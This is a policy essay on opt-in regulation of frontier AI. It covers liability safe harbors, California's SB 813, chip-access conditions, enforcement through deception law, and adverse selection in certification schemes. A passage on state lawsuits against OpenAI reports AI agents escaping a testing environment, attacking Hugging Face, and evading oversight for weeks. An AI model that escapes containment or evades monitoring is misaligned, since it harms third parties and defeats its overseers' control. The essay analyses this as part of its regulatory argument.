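The best-known incentive in AI proposals is protection from lawsuits, and Ball's 2025 plan is the main example. Ball regards tort law as America's default system for governing frontier AI. If someone used a model to commit fraud, the victims might sue the developer for negligence, and a court would decide whether the developer had taken enough care. Ball objects that judges and juries with no expertise would then write the first real standards for AI safety, in whatever order the cases arrived. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault. Phone and electricity companies generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes, and Ball thinks AI developers should get similar treatment if they accept oversight in return.

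The plan has seven steps:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which publishes technical standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer receives a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
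4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its license.
5. The safe harbor does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. The private body can revoke a developer's safe harbor for failing to comply.
7. The commission can revoke the license of a private body that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

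The protection from lawsuits has substantial exclusions. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital normally couldn't sue the developer. But if a model the developer was using in-house escaped from its secure environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue. The developer would also remain liable for ordinary workplace and property accidents, and under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. The plan doesn't govern self-driving cars, robots or drones.

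Ball also offers softer versions. In one, the full safe harbor would cover only incidents below a damage cap, such as $500 million in property damage or a stated number of deaths. Above the cap, the developer would get either no protection or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that the court would assume the developer was careful unless the evidence showed otherwise. Someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial, so Ball suggests that the statute name a neutral party to do it. Another version would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption against every kind of tort claim. This protection would be broader but weaker, and Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join.

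A cap with no protection above it seems better for a scheme aimed at catastrophes. The state laws set their threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion, so a developer would remain fully liable for any such disaster. It would be protected only from smaller suits, which are likely to be more common. Liability can deter only so much, however, because a company can't pay more than it has.

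Revoking a certifier's license would also end the safe harbor of every developer it had certified. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument" and intends it to discourage the commission from revoking licenses except for serious misconduct. The rule also makes joining less attractive, because a developer's protection depends partly on its rivals' conduct. The size of this effect would depend on whether the developer also lost protection for harms that had already happened, and on how quickly it could find another certifier.

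Ball credits much of the design to "regulatory markets," an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government licenses several private regulators in each field, and these compete for companies on cost and quality. They expected the regulators to invent new methods of oversight, including some that use AI. Companies must choose a regulator in their version, although they can switch. Ball made joining optional, so that the private regulators would also have to compete with ordinary tort law. This makes the idea more attractive to developers, but the scheme can't bind a company that prefers to risk lawsuits.

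### Three objections to a liability shield

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 contains the fullest criticism. The bill resembled Ball's plan but offered much broader protection. Its first detailed version protected businesses using a certified model as well as the model's developer, and withheld protection only for intentional misconduct.

The committee worried most about losing deterrence. The risk of a negligence suit gives a company a reason to look for dangers and fix them. Once certified, a developer would have little financial reason to do more than its certifier required. A business using the model might even avoid investigating it, since knowing about a defect could make a later injury look intentional.

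Ball's plan answers part of this. A developer that ignored an obvious danger might well count as reckless, and the private bodies are supposed to require more care than tort law does. Ball also doubts that lawsuits deter very precisely, because almost all are dismissed or settled and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. But a certified developer would face little penalty between annual audits for ordinary carelessness, which negligence law is meant to deter. Some evidence from pollution suggests that liability can work. Innes and Sam estimate that laws holding polluters liable regardless of fault reduced toxic releases by 25 to 30 percent, though the effect was weakly significant in one of their models and not significant in the other.

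The second concern, as the committee points out, is that immunity forces injured people to bear losses they aren't responsible for. In one of its examples, a company notices serious problems with certified self-driving software but deploys the vehicles anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can't sue the company or the developer. Ball's exclusions would prevent that outcome. But if someone misused a model, the victim could sue only that person, who may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to identify.

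Ball replies that tort law compensates people badly, since only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. An estimated 85 percent reaches them under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal alternative to suing vaccine makers. This is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's outline doesn't include one, so a victim of misuse would lose an inefficient remedy against the developer without getting a replacement. A legislature could require certified developers to pay into a fund, which would shift some of the cost of the inducement from victims to the companies that benefit.

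The committee expected private certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. To prevent this, Ball relies on license reviews and on the rule that a certifier's failure exposes all its clients. The plan also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff may come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their investments in it. These measures would help, but they would not answer Thomas's objection about certifiers with very few clients.

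Another weakness of SB 813's first version was that removing a model's certificate after an injury would not have restored the victim's right to sue, because the developer's protection depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. A coalition of California advocacy groups complained that a developer would keep this protection even while the attorney general was acting against its certifier.

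### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent oversight of AI, sponsored SB 813. According to the committee, Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the plan appeared, though the paper states that its views are Ball's own.

The version before the committee in April 2025 made certification an affirmative defense, so a defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that the model was certified. The attorney general would have designated the certifiers. Trial lawyers and business groups objected. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good safety standard, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights because of a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague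 and thought the attorney general's office lacked the necessary technical expertise.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Businesses using the model lost their protection. The committee approved the bill 10–0 with these changes. LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026) records that the bill then stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in May 2025 and returned in a new form in January 2026.

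The January version apparently no longer included the presumption. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists no legal benefit for developers in its summary of that version. A note on the bill's cost mentions the presumption, but it also uses the old name for the certifiers, so it probably describes the earlier text. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives." The Senate passed the bill 31–7.

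In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a clause about lawsuits over harm from AI systems. The fact that an auditor had assessed a system under the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The trial lawyers had said courts could already do something close to this.

The enacted text, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, keeps that clause but drops the immunity and the presumption. A court may consider an audit, but it doesn't have to assume that the developer was careful, and the clause doesn't specify which side the audit should help. Under the law, no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (its name for a state-designated auditor), and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability. The law also weakens the market premium by requiring the state to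 announce that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system.

SB 813 may still help a future opt-in regime, because it requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 who is competent to audit AI and how to keep those auditors independent. A later scheme could use the same auditors and offer developers a better incentive to join.

Legislators in other states have taken up parts of the design. TechNet's letter opposing SB 813 lists Ohio's HB 628, which proposes independent verification organizations, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5. TechNet complains that developers could face conflicting standards, and it doesn't mention liability protection in either bill. California's experience suggests that such protection would be hard to pass. Protection strong enough to attract developers alarms people who represent victims, and weaker versions leave companies unsure why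 they should join.

### Making advanced chips conditional on joining

A government could instead put developers who stay out at a disadvantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies get the newest AI chips only if they take part in a safety scheme. They would at first have to tell the government about planned training runs. Later duties could include assessing risks before training, strengthening protection against theft, undergoing data center audits, and getting official permission before releasing a risky model.

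Access to chips is a promising incentive because frontier developers need so many chips and few companies can make them, with only one to three firms involved in many steps of the supply chain. If access depended on joining, almost any frontier developer would accept expensive duties to keep it. This could secure much stronger commitments than a label or a faster permit could, without requiring injured people to give up their right to sue.

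However, joining would hardly be voluntary. A developer that couldn't buy new chips would soon fall behind, so the condition would work much like a license for any company that wants to stay at the frontier. Legislators who could pass such a law could perhaps pass a mandate too. The condition would also lose force if developers learned to train frontier models with fewer chips or to spread the work across many ordinary computers, and the proposal acknowledges that its scenarios depend on this not happening.

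Ball opposes using chips to govern AI within the United States. American chip policy has so far tried to deny computing power to rival countries, and Ball thinks it would make no sense to deny it to the domestic economy. Ball also warns that monitoring devices inside the chips would create a security hole, and possibly a way for the government to spy on users. A simple condition on sales wouldn't need such devices, but it would need controls on resale and on renting computing power, or developers who hadn't joined could get the same chips through someone else.

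Ball much prefers a smaller bargain, in which the government relaxes federal permitting for large data centers that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. Companies that want to build quickly would have a clear reason to accept, and the others could still apply for permits the ordinary way. The security requirements would also apply to a particular building, which inspectors could check. The bargain could help protect model weights from theft, but it would do little about how developers test their models or decide to release them.

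## Making the promise legally enforceable

A developer that joins a scheme for its benefits may later find one of its duties expensive. Whether it still complies will depend largely on who can sue it, what a court can order and how hard the case is to prove. Four legal devices can make those duties binding when a developer joins, and many schemes combine them.

### Four legal devices

*Deception law* forbids companies to mislead their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and to affect the customer's decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company can therefore break the law by falsely announcing that it follows a standard, even if it was free to ignore that standard.

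*A protected word or mark* is one that only approved firms may use. The owner of a certification logo can sue a firm that displays it without permission, and a legislature can reserve a word, as Congress did with "organic." Misuse is fairly easy to prove, because the firm either had permission or it didn't. But a firm that stops using the mark is free of the duties that came with it.

*A contract or license* binds a developer to the other party, such as a government agency that supplies computing power. The usual remedy is money to cover the other party's loss. This works poorly for safety duties, because if a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the agency has no loss that a court can measure. The contract can instead fix a sum in advance, though American courts won't enforce it if it is plainly a punishment. The contract can also let outsiders sue, as the European Union's standard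 contracts for exporting personal data do for the people whose data is exported.

A statute can set out duties and penalties and let each firm decide whether to be bound by them. The clauses in the three state AI laws that let developers adopt a federal standard work this way. So did Australia's grocery code, which bound the supermarket chains that signed up. An official can sue a firm for breaching its duties without showing that the breach misled or harmed anyone. However, getting a legislature to pass such a statute is difficult.

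| Device | Who can sue | Usual remedy | What they must prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception law | The FTC, state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | An order to stop; fines under many state laws | A misleading claim that mattered to customers |
| Protected word or mark | The mark's owner, or officials if a statute reserves the word | An order to stop, sometimes with damages or fines | Use without permission |
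| Contract or license | The other party, and any outsiders to whom the contract gives the right | Money, termination or an order to perform | The agreement, the breach and usually a loss |
| Statute that binds whoever signs | The officials the statute names | The penalties the statute sets | That the firm opted in and broke a duty |

### How the Data Privacy Framework binds its members

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework relies mainly on deception law. EU law restricts the export of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. Since 2023, American companies have been able to receive such data by promising to follow a set of privacy principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* calls the decision to enter "entirely voluntary" but adds that "effective compliance is compulsory."

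An Ohio company that runs booking software for German hotels, for example, can join the program only if the FTC, the Department of Transportation or a similar body has jurisdiction over it, so every member has an enforcer from the start. One of the company's officers then certifies to the Commerce Department that it follows the principles, a step called self-certification. The officer describes the data the company will receive, says how it will verify its own compliance, and names an independent body that will hear complaints free of charge.

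The company must also declare in its privacy policy that it follows the principles. A first-time applicant can't publish that claim until the department finds its submission complete. The department then adds the company to a public list, and the company can start receiving data under the framework. None of these steps involves an inspection. Members may check their own compliance each year or hire someone else to do it. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, a June 2026 notice about the program's paperwork, gives an average of 40 minutes per response.

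The public declaration makes the duties enforceable. No general American law requires the Ohio company to follow these principles, but once it has told the public that it does, a serious breach makes that statement false, and the FTC can treat that as deception. Lying to the department can also be a crime.

Most complaints never reach the FTC. The company has 45 days to answer a complaint. The complaint can then go to the independent body, and any part that remains unresolved can go to binding arbitration. An arbitrator can order the company to correct or delete a person's data but can't award money. Alex Greenstein, who directs the program at the Commerce Department, says it takes "fairly serious malfeasance" for a case to reach the FTC (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Even then, the FTC normally starts by seeking an order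 for the company to stop, and it can seek civil penalties if the company violates that order.

Members must recertify every year. The department removes a company from the list if it misses its renewal, withdraws or persistently breaks the principles. It also publishes a record of former members with the reason for each removal. A company renewing a lapsed membership must confirm that it followed the principles during the gap.

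A company that wants to leave must notify the department in advance and say what it will do with the data it has already received. It can return or delete the data, or protect it by another approved method, such as the EU's standard contracts. It can also keep the data under the original principles if it reaffirms that promise every year for as long as it holds the data. A company that the department removes for persistent violations must return or delete all the data.

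This trailing duty seems fair because the company got the data only by making the promise. The same reasoning would support requiring developers to keep monitoring the models they released as members, even after they resign.

Duball reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. The June notice has a higher figure, 4,575, but that counts respondents to the program's paperwork and may include companies that have left. Either way, membership is below the roughly 5,300 that the previous program had when it ended in 2020. Some companies may have decided that the EU's standard contracts were safer after courts struck down two programs in a row.

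### False members and few penalties

The oldest of the three programs, Safe Harbor, ran from 2000 to 2015 and also relied on self-certification. In 2008 Galexia, an Australian consulting firm, checked the program's membership for a study called *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?* The government's list had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 remained after Galexia removed duplicates and lapsed members. Of those, 348 met the basic requirements that Galexia checked, which included naming an independent body to hear complaints. Galexia also found 206 organizations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

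The FTC didn't bring a Safe Harbor case until 2009. It eventually brought 39, and 36 of them concerned false claims of membership, mostly by companies that had let their certification lapse. In the other three, the FTC accused Google, Facebook and Myspace of breaking the program's privacy principles. The successor program, Privacy Shield, ran from 2016 to 2020 and led to a little over 20 cases, most of them also about membership.

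The imbalance probably exists because membership is easier to check than compliance. Anyone can compare a company's website with a public list in a few minutes, but finding out what the company did with people's data takes an investigation. An AI safety scheme that relied on the same device might be good at catching companies that falsely claimed to belong but poor at catching members that skimped on testing.

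The penalties also came late. Google and Facebook paid no fine when they settled their original cases, which covered more than Safe Harbor. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting orders. A system that mainly punishes the second offense may be tolerable for privacy, but it is poorly suited to dangers where the first offense could be catastrophic.

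### Why EU courts struck down both earlier programs

WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that the court invalidated Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020 because American surveillance practices didn't meet EU standards for privacy and redress. Members' poor compliance was not the reason for either ruling. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

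Members could not have resolved the court's objections to US surveillance by improving their own conduct, because a company that followed every principle could still have to hand data to American intelligence agencies. In 2015 the court objected that US law allowed those agencies broad access to Europeans' communications and gave Europeans no way to challenge it. Privacy Shield added an ombudsperson to hear complaints about surveillance, but in 2020 the court found that the ombudsperson couldn't issue binding orders to the agencies and that the surveillance went further than strictly necessary.

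In 2015, the court accepted self-certification in principle but said that its reliability depended on effective ways of detecting and supervising violations. Galexia's findings suggest that Safe Harbor would have had trouble meeting that test.

After the 2020 ruling, the Commerce Department told Privacy Shield's members that they still had to keep their promises, even though they had lost their main reason for joining. Given this precedent, a frontier developer offered a safe harbor from lawsuits would probably want its duties to end if a court struck the safe harbor down, but a government worried about models already in use would have reason to refuse.

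The current framework survived a challenge in September 2025, when the EU's General Court dismissed a case by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. Latombe has asked the Court of Justice to overturn that judgment and annul the EU decision on which the framework rests, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025). Duball reported in November 2026 that the appeal was still pending. Latombe's arguments again concern surveillance, including whether the American court that reviews Europeans' complaints is independent.

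A newer objection arises from Trump v. Slaughter, in which the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. Schrems's organization, noyb, responded with an article headlined *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July, the board of European data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework, and in August Schrems said a new challenge was being drafted. Greenstein sees no practical effect, because the FTC still has the same power to police companies' promises.

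Greenstein is right about the FTC's powers, but an agency can keep all its powers and stop using them. If the FTC were the only enforcer of an AI safety scheme, a president who wanted American developers to move faster could weaken the scheme without changing its text. Letting state attorneys general enforce it too would make that harder.

### Could a safety pledge support a deception claim?

Several states are already testing deception law against an AI company. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that at least four of these suits rest on state consumer fraud acts.

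Much of the states' case is about harm to children and dangerous advice, but they also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and continues to improve them.

It is difficult to build a case on the word "adequate," because OpenAI can produce experts who think its testing was adequate. California's suit, filed in November, includes a more specific allegation about an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges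 that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight," but missed signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, its own records should show whether anyone was monitoring the tests.

None of these claims depends on a signed pledge, and a pledge would raise extra problems. Deception law protects customers, but companies usually sign pledges in front of governments. California's courts have read the law broadly. In 2002 the state's supreme court let a case go ahead against Nike over its public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, because it held that the statements were commercial speech. Even so, many customers have never heard of the safety pledges, so a plaintiff might struggle to show that a pledge affected what anyone bought. The case would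 be stronger if the developer had quoted the pledge in its sales material.

Another problem is that pledges are mostly about the future. A company that says "we will test every model" and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied. A claim about current practice, such as "we test every model", is easier to disprove. A company can also withdraw a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its safety guarantee, and customers who buy after that would have difficulty arguing that the old promise misled them.

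A signature on something like the Joint Commitment would therefore probably not be enough to win a deception case. Such a case might well succeed if the company repeats a specific claim about its current practice to customers and its own records contradict that claim.

The penalties could be large. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas, which filed its own suit later in October, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. A hundred violations would reach $1 million, the most that California's frontier AI law allows for a single violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could be far higher. Texas also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a similar demand in Florida's June suit.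 An opt-in scheme could create some of this pressure by having a named executive sign an annual statement of compliance, as the privacy framework does.

Some of the states want court orders that go well beyond correcting a false claim. Texas is asking for a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October suits seek to restrict self-improving AI unless the developer can show that the AI is aligned with human values. Such orders would impose duties that OpenAI never promised to accept, so a court might prefer to order OpenAI to stop making the claim.

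Private groups can also sue under some of these laws. Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under that law must show they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties.

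Relying on deception law alone would also give developers a reason to promise less, as the state framework laws do. The privacy framework avoids this by making the declaration a condition of receiving the data. An AI scheme could do the same by giving its inducement only to developers that publish a declaration using the scheme's fixed wording.

### Turning a vague promise into an enforceable one

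That wording would have to be much more precise than most pledges. Suppose a developer promises to "thoroughly test our most capable models for serious risks before release and act responsibly on the results." Proving that the developer had broken this promise would be very hard, because almost every phrase contains a loophole.

| Vague words | The way out | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "our most capable models" | The developer says another of its models is more capable | Any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations |
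| "thoroughly test" | A week of in-house testing was thorough enough | An approved outside tester completes the scheme's published tests |
| "serious risks" | The developer didn't consider this risk serious | The risks covered by those tests, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons |
| "before release" | The model was only in use in-house | Before any outsider except the tester has access, and before the model first connects to the internet |
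| "act responsibly on the results" | The developer discussed the results and went ahead | No access or connection until the model is within the published limits |

The enforceable version might read as follows (the figures for time and money are invented):

> An approved tester must complete the scheme's published tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The member must not give anyone except the tester access to the model, and must prevent the model from connecting to the public internet, until 10 days after the member files a report from the tester showing that the model is within every published limit. The member is responsible for any connection, intended or not. A member that breaches either duty owes $5 million for each day the breach lasts.

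An enforcer could prove a breach with the training records, the tester's report and the date of first access or connection. The words "intended or not" are needed for incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't released those models, so a promise about testing before release wouldn't have covered them. A ban on deliberately connecting an untested model to the internet might not have covered them either, because the agents found their own way out.

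A developer could get around precise terms by training a dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, or by tuning a model to do well on the published tests. The tests will also go out of date, perhaps within months.

Broader wording can work when courts and regulators have had time to work out what it means. The privacy principles require only "reasonable and appropriate" security, and in 2025 the FTC accused GoDaddy, a web hosting company, of falsely claiming to comply with Privacy Shield, on the grounds that its security was poor. The FTC could draw on years of data security cases. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a duty to take "reasonable care" would be a useful backup to the precise duties but a weak substitute for them.

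## Setting the entry standard and predicting who joins

Precise duties and a willing enforcer do little good if the wrong companies join, or if those that join already do everything the scheme requires. Who joins depends largely on the entry standard, which is what a company must show before it receives the benefits of membership.

A weak standard invites adverse selection, because companies with bad records gain more from the respectability of membership than companies with good records do.

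A strict standard forces companies with bad practices to reform or stay out if the certifier actually checks compliance. But companies that already nearly meet the standard tend to join first, so the badge is accurate even though the scheme causes little improvement beyond what would have happened anyway.

For frontier AI, low additionality is probably a less serious problem than a weak standard. A developer that changes nothing when it joins may still be unable, two years later, to drop a safety test to beat a rival's release date. A binding scheme can therefore be worth having even if at first it only holds careful developers to what they already do. A weak standard can be worse than no scheme, because it gives customers false confidence and may give legal protection to the companies most likely to cause harm.

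### Privacy seals on unsafe websites

In the early 2000s, a website could reassure visitors by displaying a privacy seal. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal, and BBBOnline, an arm of the Better Business Bureau, issued a rival one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites to see whether those with these seals were safer.

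Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used the company's ratings as a measure of safety that didn't come from the certifiers. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a different email address in each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware.

By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, or 5.4 percent. The figure for sites without the seal was 2.5 percent. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show when a seal should make a visitor more confident:

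*P(seal | safe site) > P(seal | unsafe site)*

A seal is evidence that a site is safe only if safe sites are more likely than unsafe ones to have it. About 0.17 percent of the safe sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of the unsafe ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

The gap may exist because TRUSTe's members ran more complicated sites, which can fail an automated test in more ways. Edelman therefore looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

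BBBOnline did better. Of its 287 certified sites, 3 were untrustworthy, compared with the 7 or so expected from the rate among other sites. That difference is too small to be statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds among the more complicated sites, but the estimate printed for that group is in the opposite direction, and it isn't statistically significant either. The safest conclusion is that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem, but its members weren't necessarily safer than average.

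The certifier TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, while BBBOnline evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. BBBOnline's thoroughness made it slow, and it had a backlog of applicants. It reported only 631 certificates and eventually closed the program to newcomers. A certifier for frontier AI would probably not face such a backlog, because it would have only a handful of developers to examine.

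TRUSTe's standard also required some things that sites already had to do. Edelman points out that federal law already required sites to let people unsubscribe from emails, and that the card networks already required them to encrypt credit card numbers.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that about 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly.

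The objection to SiteAdvisor is partly fair, because a site could fail its tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman acknowledges that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for TRUSTe's seal. But he thinks visitors saw the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Customers could easily make the same mistake about an AI safety certificate that covered help with biological weapons but not with cyberattacks.

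TRUSTe was less convincing about four bad sites Edelman had named. It said two had left the program and a third had appeared on its membership list by mistake. It still certified the fourth, which made tracking software that sometimes ended up on people's computers without their consent. In a comment under TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on its behalf that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out. If so, TRUSTe's own screening had missed problems that an outside researcher found.

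The membership also seems to have worsened over time. Edelman took TRUSTe's old membership lists and looked up each site's current rating. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy. The untrustworthy share stayed near or below 2.5 percent until early 2004, then rose to 3.4 percent of 1,554 members by January 2006. This is lower than the 5.4 percent figure, presumably because it includes members outside the most popular sites. Since Edelman had no ratings from earlier years, a member that became untrustworthy in 2005 would also be counted as untrustworthy in 2000.

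Edelman's explanation is that reputable companies founded TRUSTe and gave its seal a good name, and less reputable sites could then exploit that name because users were slow to notice the change. The same could happen to an AI certificate. If its first holders were well-regarded developers, an early evaluation of the certificate would look excellent, and it would be most valuable to careless developers who applied next.

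### Dirty and clean companies in industry programs

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of practice, is a larger test of weak screening. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's toxic releases by the danger of the chemicals, then compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and sector. Companies were more likely to be members in 1990 if they polluted more than expected, worked in dirtier sectors, or were larger or better known.

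These findings don't quite show that the code attracted polluters. The industry's trade association made the code a condition of membership in 1989, and most of the 1990 members had already joined for other reasons, such as lobbying. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, but the relationship between pollution and joining was weaker.

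King and Lenox suggest that polluters may have wanted a kind of informal insurance. After an accident, a member accused of negligence could argue that it had followed accepted industry practice.

Membership doesn't seem to have made companies cleaner. Once the code was in place, non-members sped up their yearly cuts in toxicity-weighted releases by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest, as an interpretation more favorable to the program, that it may have drawn public pressure onto the companies outside it. When they measured each company's pollution relative to its industry, members also improved more slowly, but that result lost statistical significance with controls for lasting differences between companies.

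In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticize that last test because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They also found the data on changes in output unreliable, since a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the kind of company that joins. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the code will then cost Dow less. Dow is therefore more likely to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the program too. Because the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, the researchers could use facts about a company's other plants to predict membership, then check whether predicted membership went with lower pollution. The method would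 fail if cleaner technology spread easily between a company's plants, but they ran statistical tests and found no sign of this.

In an early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants, members' plants released about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. Most of that gap came from which plants had joined, since correcting for this reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

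The final version covers 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and its results are worse for the program. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The two versions differ enough to cast doubt on the exact figure, but neither found that the program reduced pollution on average.

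Responsible Care didn't require outside certification until 2002. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that partly credits his research with Lenox for the program's improvement. The pollution data in these studies end in 1996 and 2001, so the studies are evidence about self-regulation without outside checks and can't show whether certification helped.

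Other industry programs attracted better members. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 chemical, textile, and pulp and paper companies. In Lenox's summary, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programs and cleaner companies another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the less successful ones had not. TRUSTe roughly fits this pattern, since Edelman cites a report that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

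Four programs are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox presents the idea as speculation, but the reasoning is sensible. A company that expects to be expelled has little reason to pay to join, so a credible threat of expulsion can deter bad applicants even when the first review would have missed their problems.

Bad members may also keep good companies out. Lenox describes "loners", companies that improve their environmental practices but stay out of the industry program, in some cases because membership could damage their reputation. A careful AI developer might likewise decline a certificate that a careless rival already holds.

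### Strict checks and an outdated baseline

Good monitoring doesn't stop companies from joining without changing anything. The US acid rain program had some of the best monitoring of any opt-in scheme, and it still rewarded many power plants for cuts they had already made.

Congress created the program in 1990 to reduce emissions of sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The program set up a market in allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. From 1995 the rules covered 263 of the dirtiest large generating units, and other units had to comply from 2000. Utilities could volunteer some of these other units to join early. A utility that did so had to measure the unit's emissions continuously, hold an allowance for every ton, and pay a $2,000 penalty for each ton it was short. In return it received free allowances, which regulators calculated mainly from the unit's fuel use and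 emission rates in the late 1980s.

A unit might have emitted 10,000 tons a year in the late 1980s and now emit 7,000 because its owner switched to cleaner coal when that coal became cheaper. The owner can volunteer the unit, collect 10,000 allowances and sell 3,000 of them without cutting emissions any further. Another unit's emissions might have risen from 10,000 tons to 13,000. Volunteering it would leave its owner 3,000 allowances short, so the owner will probably keep it out, even if it could make some cuts cheaply.

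Montero (1999), in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, found that utilities behaved much like this. They volunteered 182 of 620 eligible units. In 1995 these units received about 1.33 million allowances and emitted about 850,000 tons. Montero estimates that they would have emitted about 1.08 million tons if they had stayed out. That leaves two quantities to compare:

- *Real cuts:* about 226,000 tons, though the estimate could be anywhere from 74,000 to 378,000.
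- *Excess allowances:* about 250,000, each of which permitted a ton of pollution in exchange for nothing.

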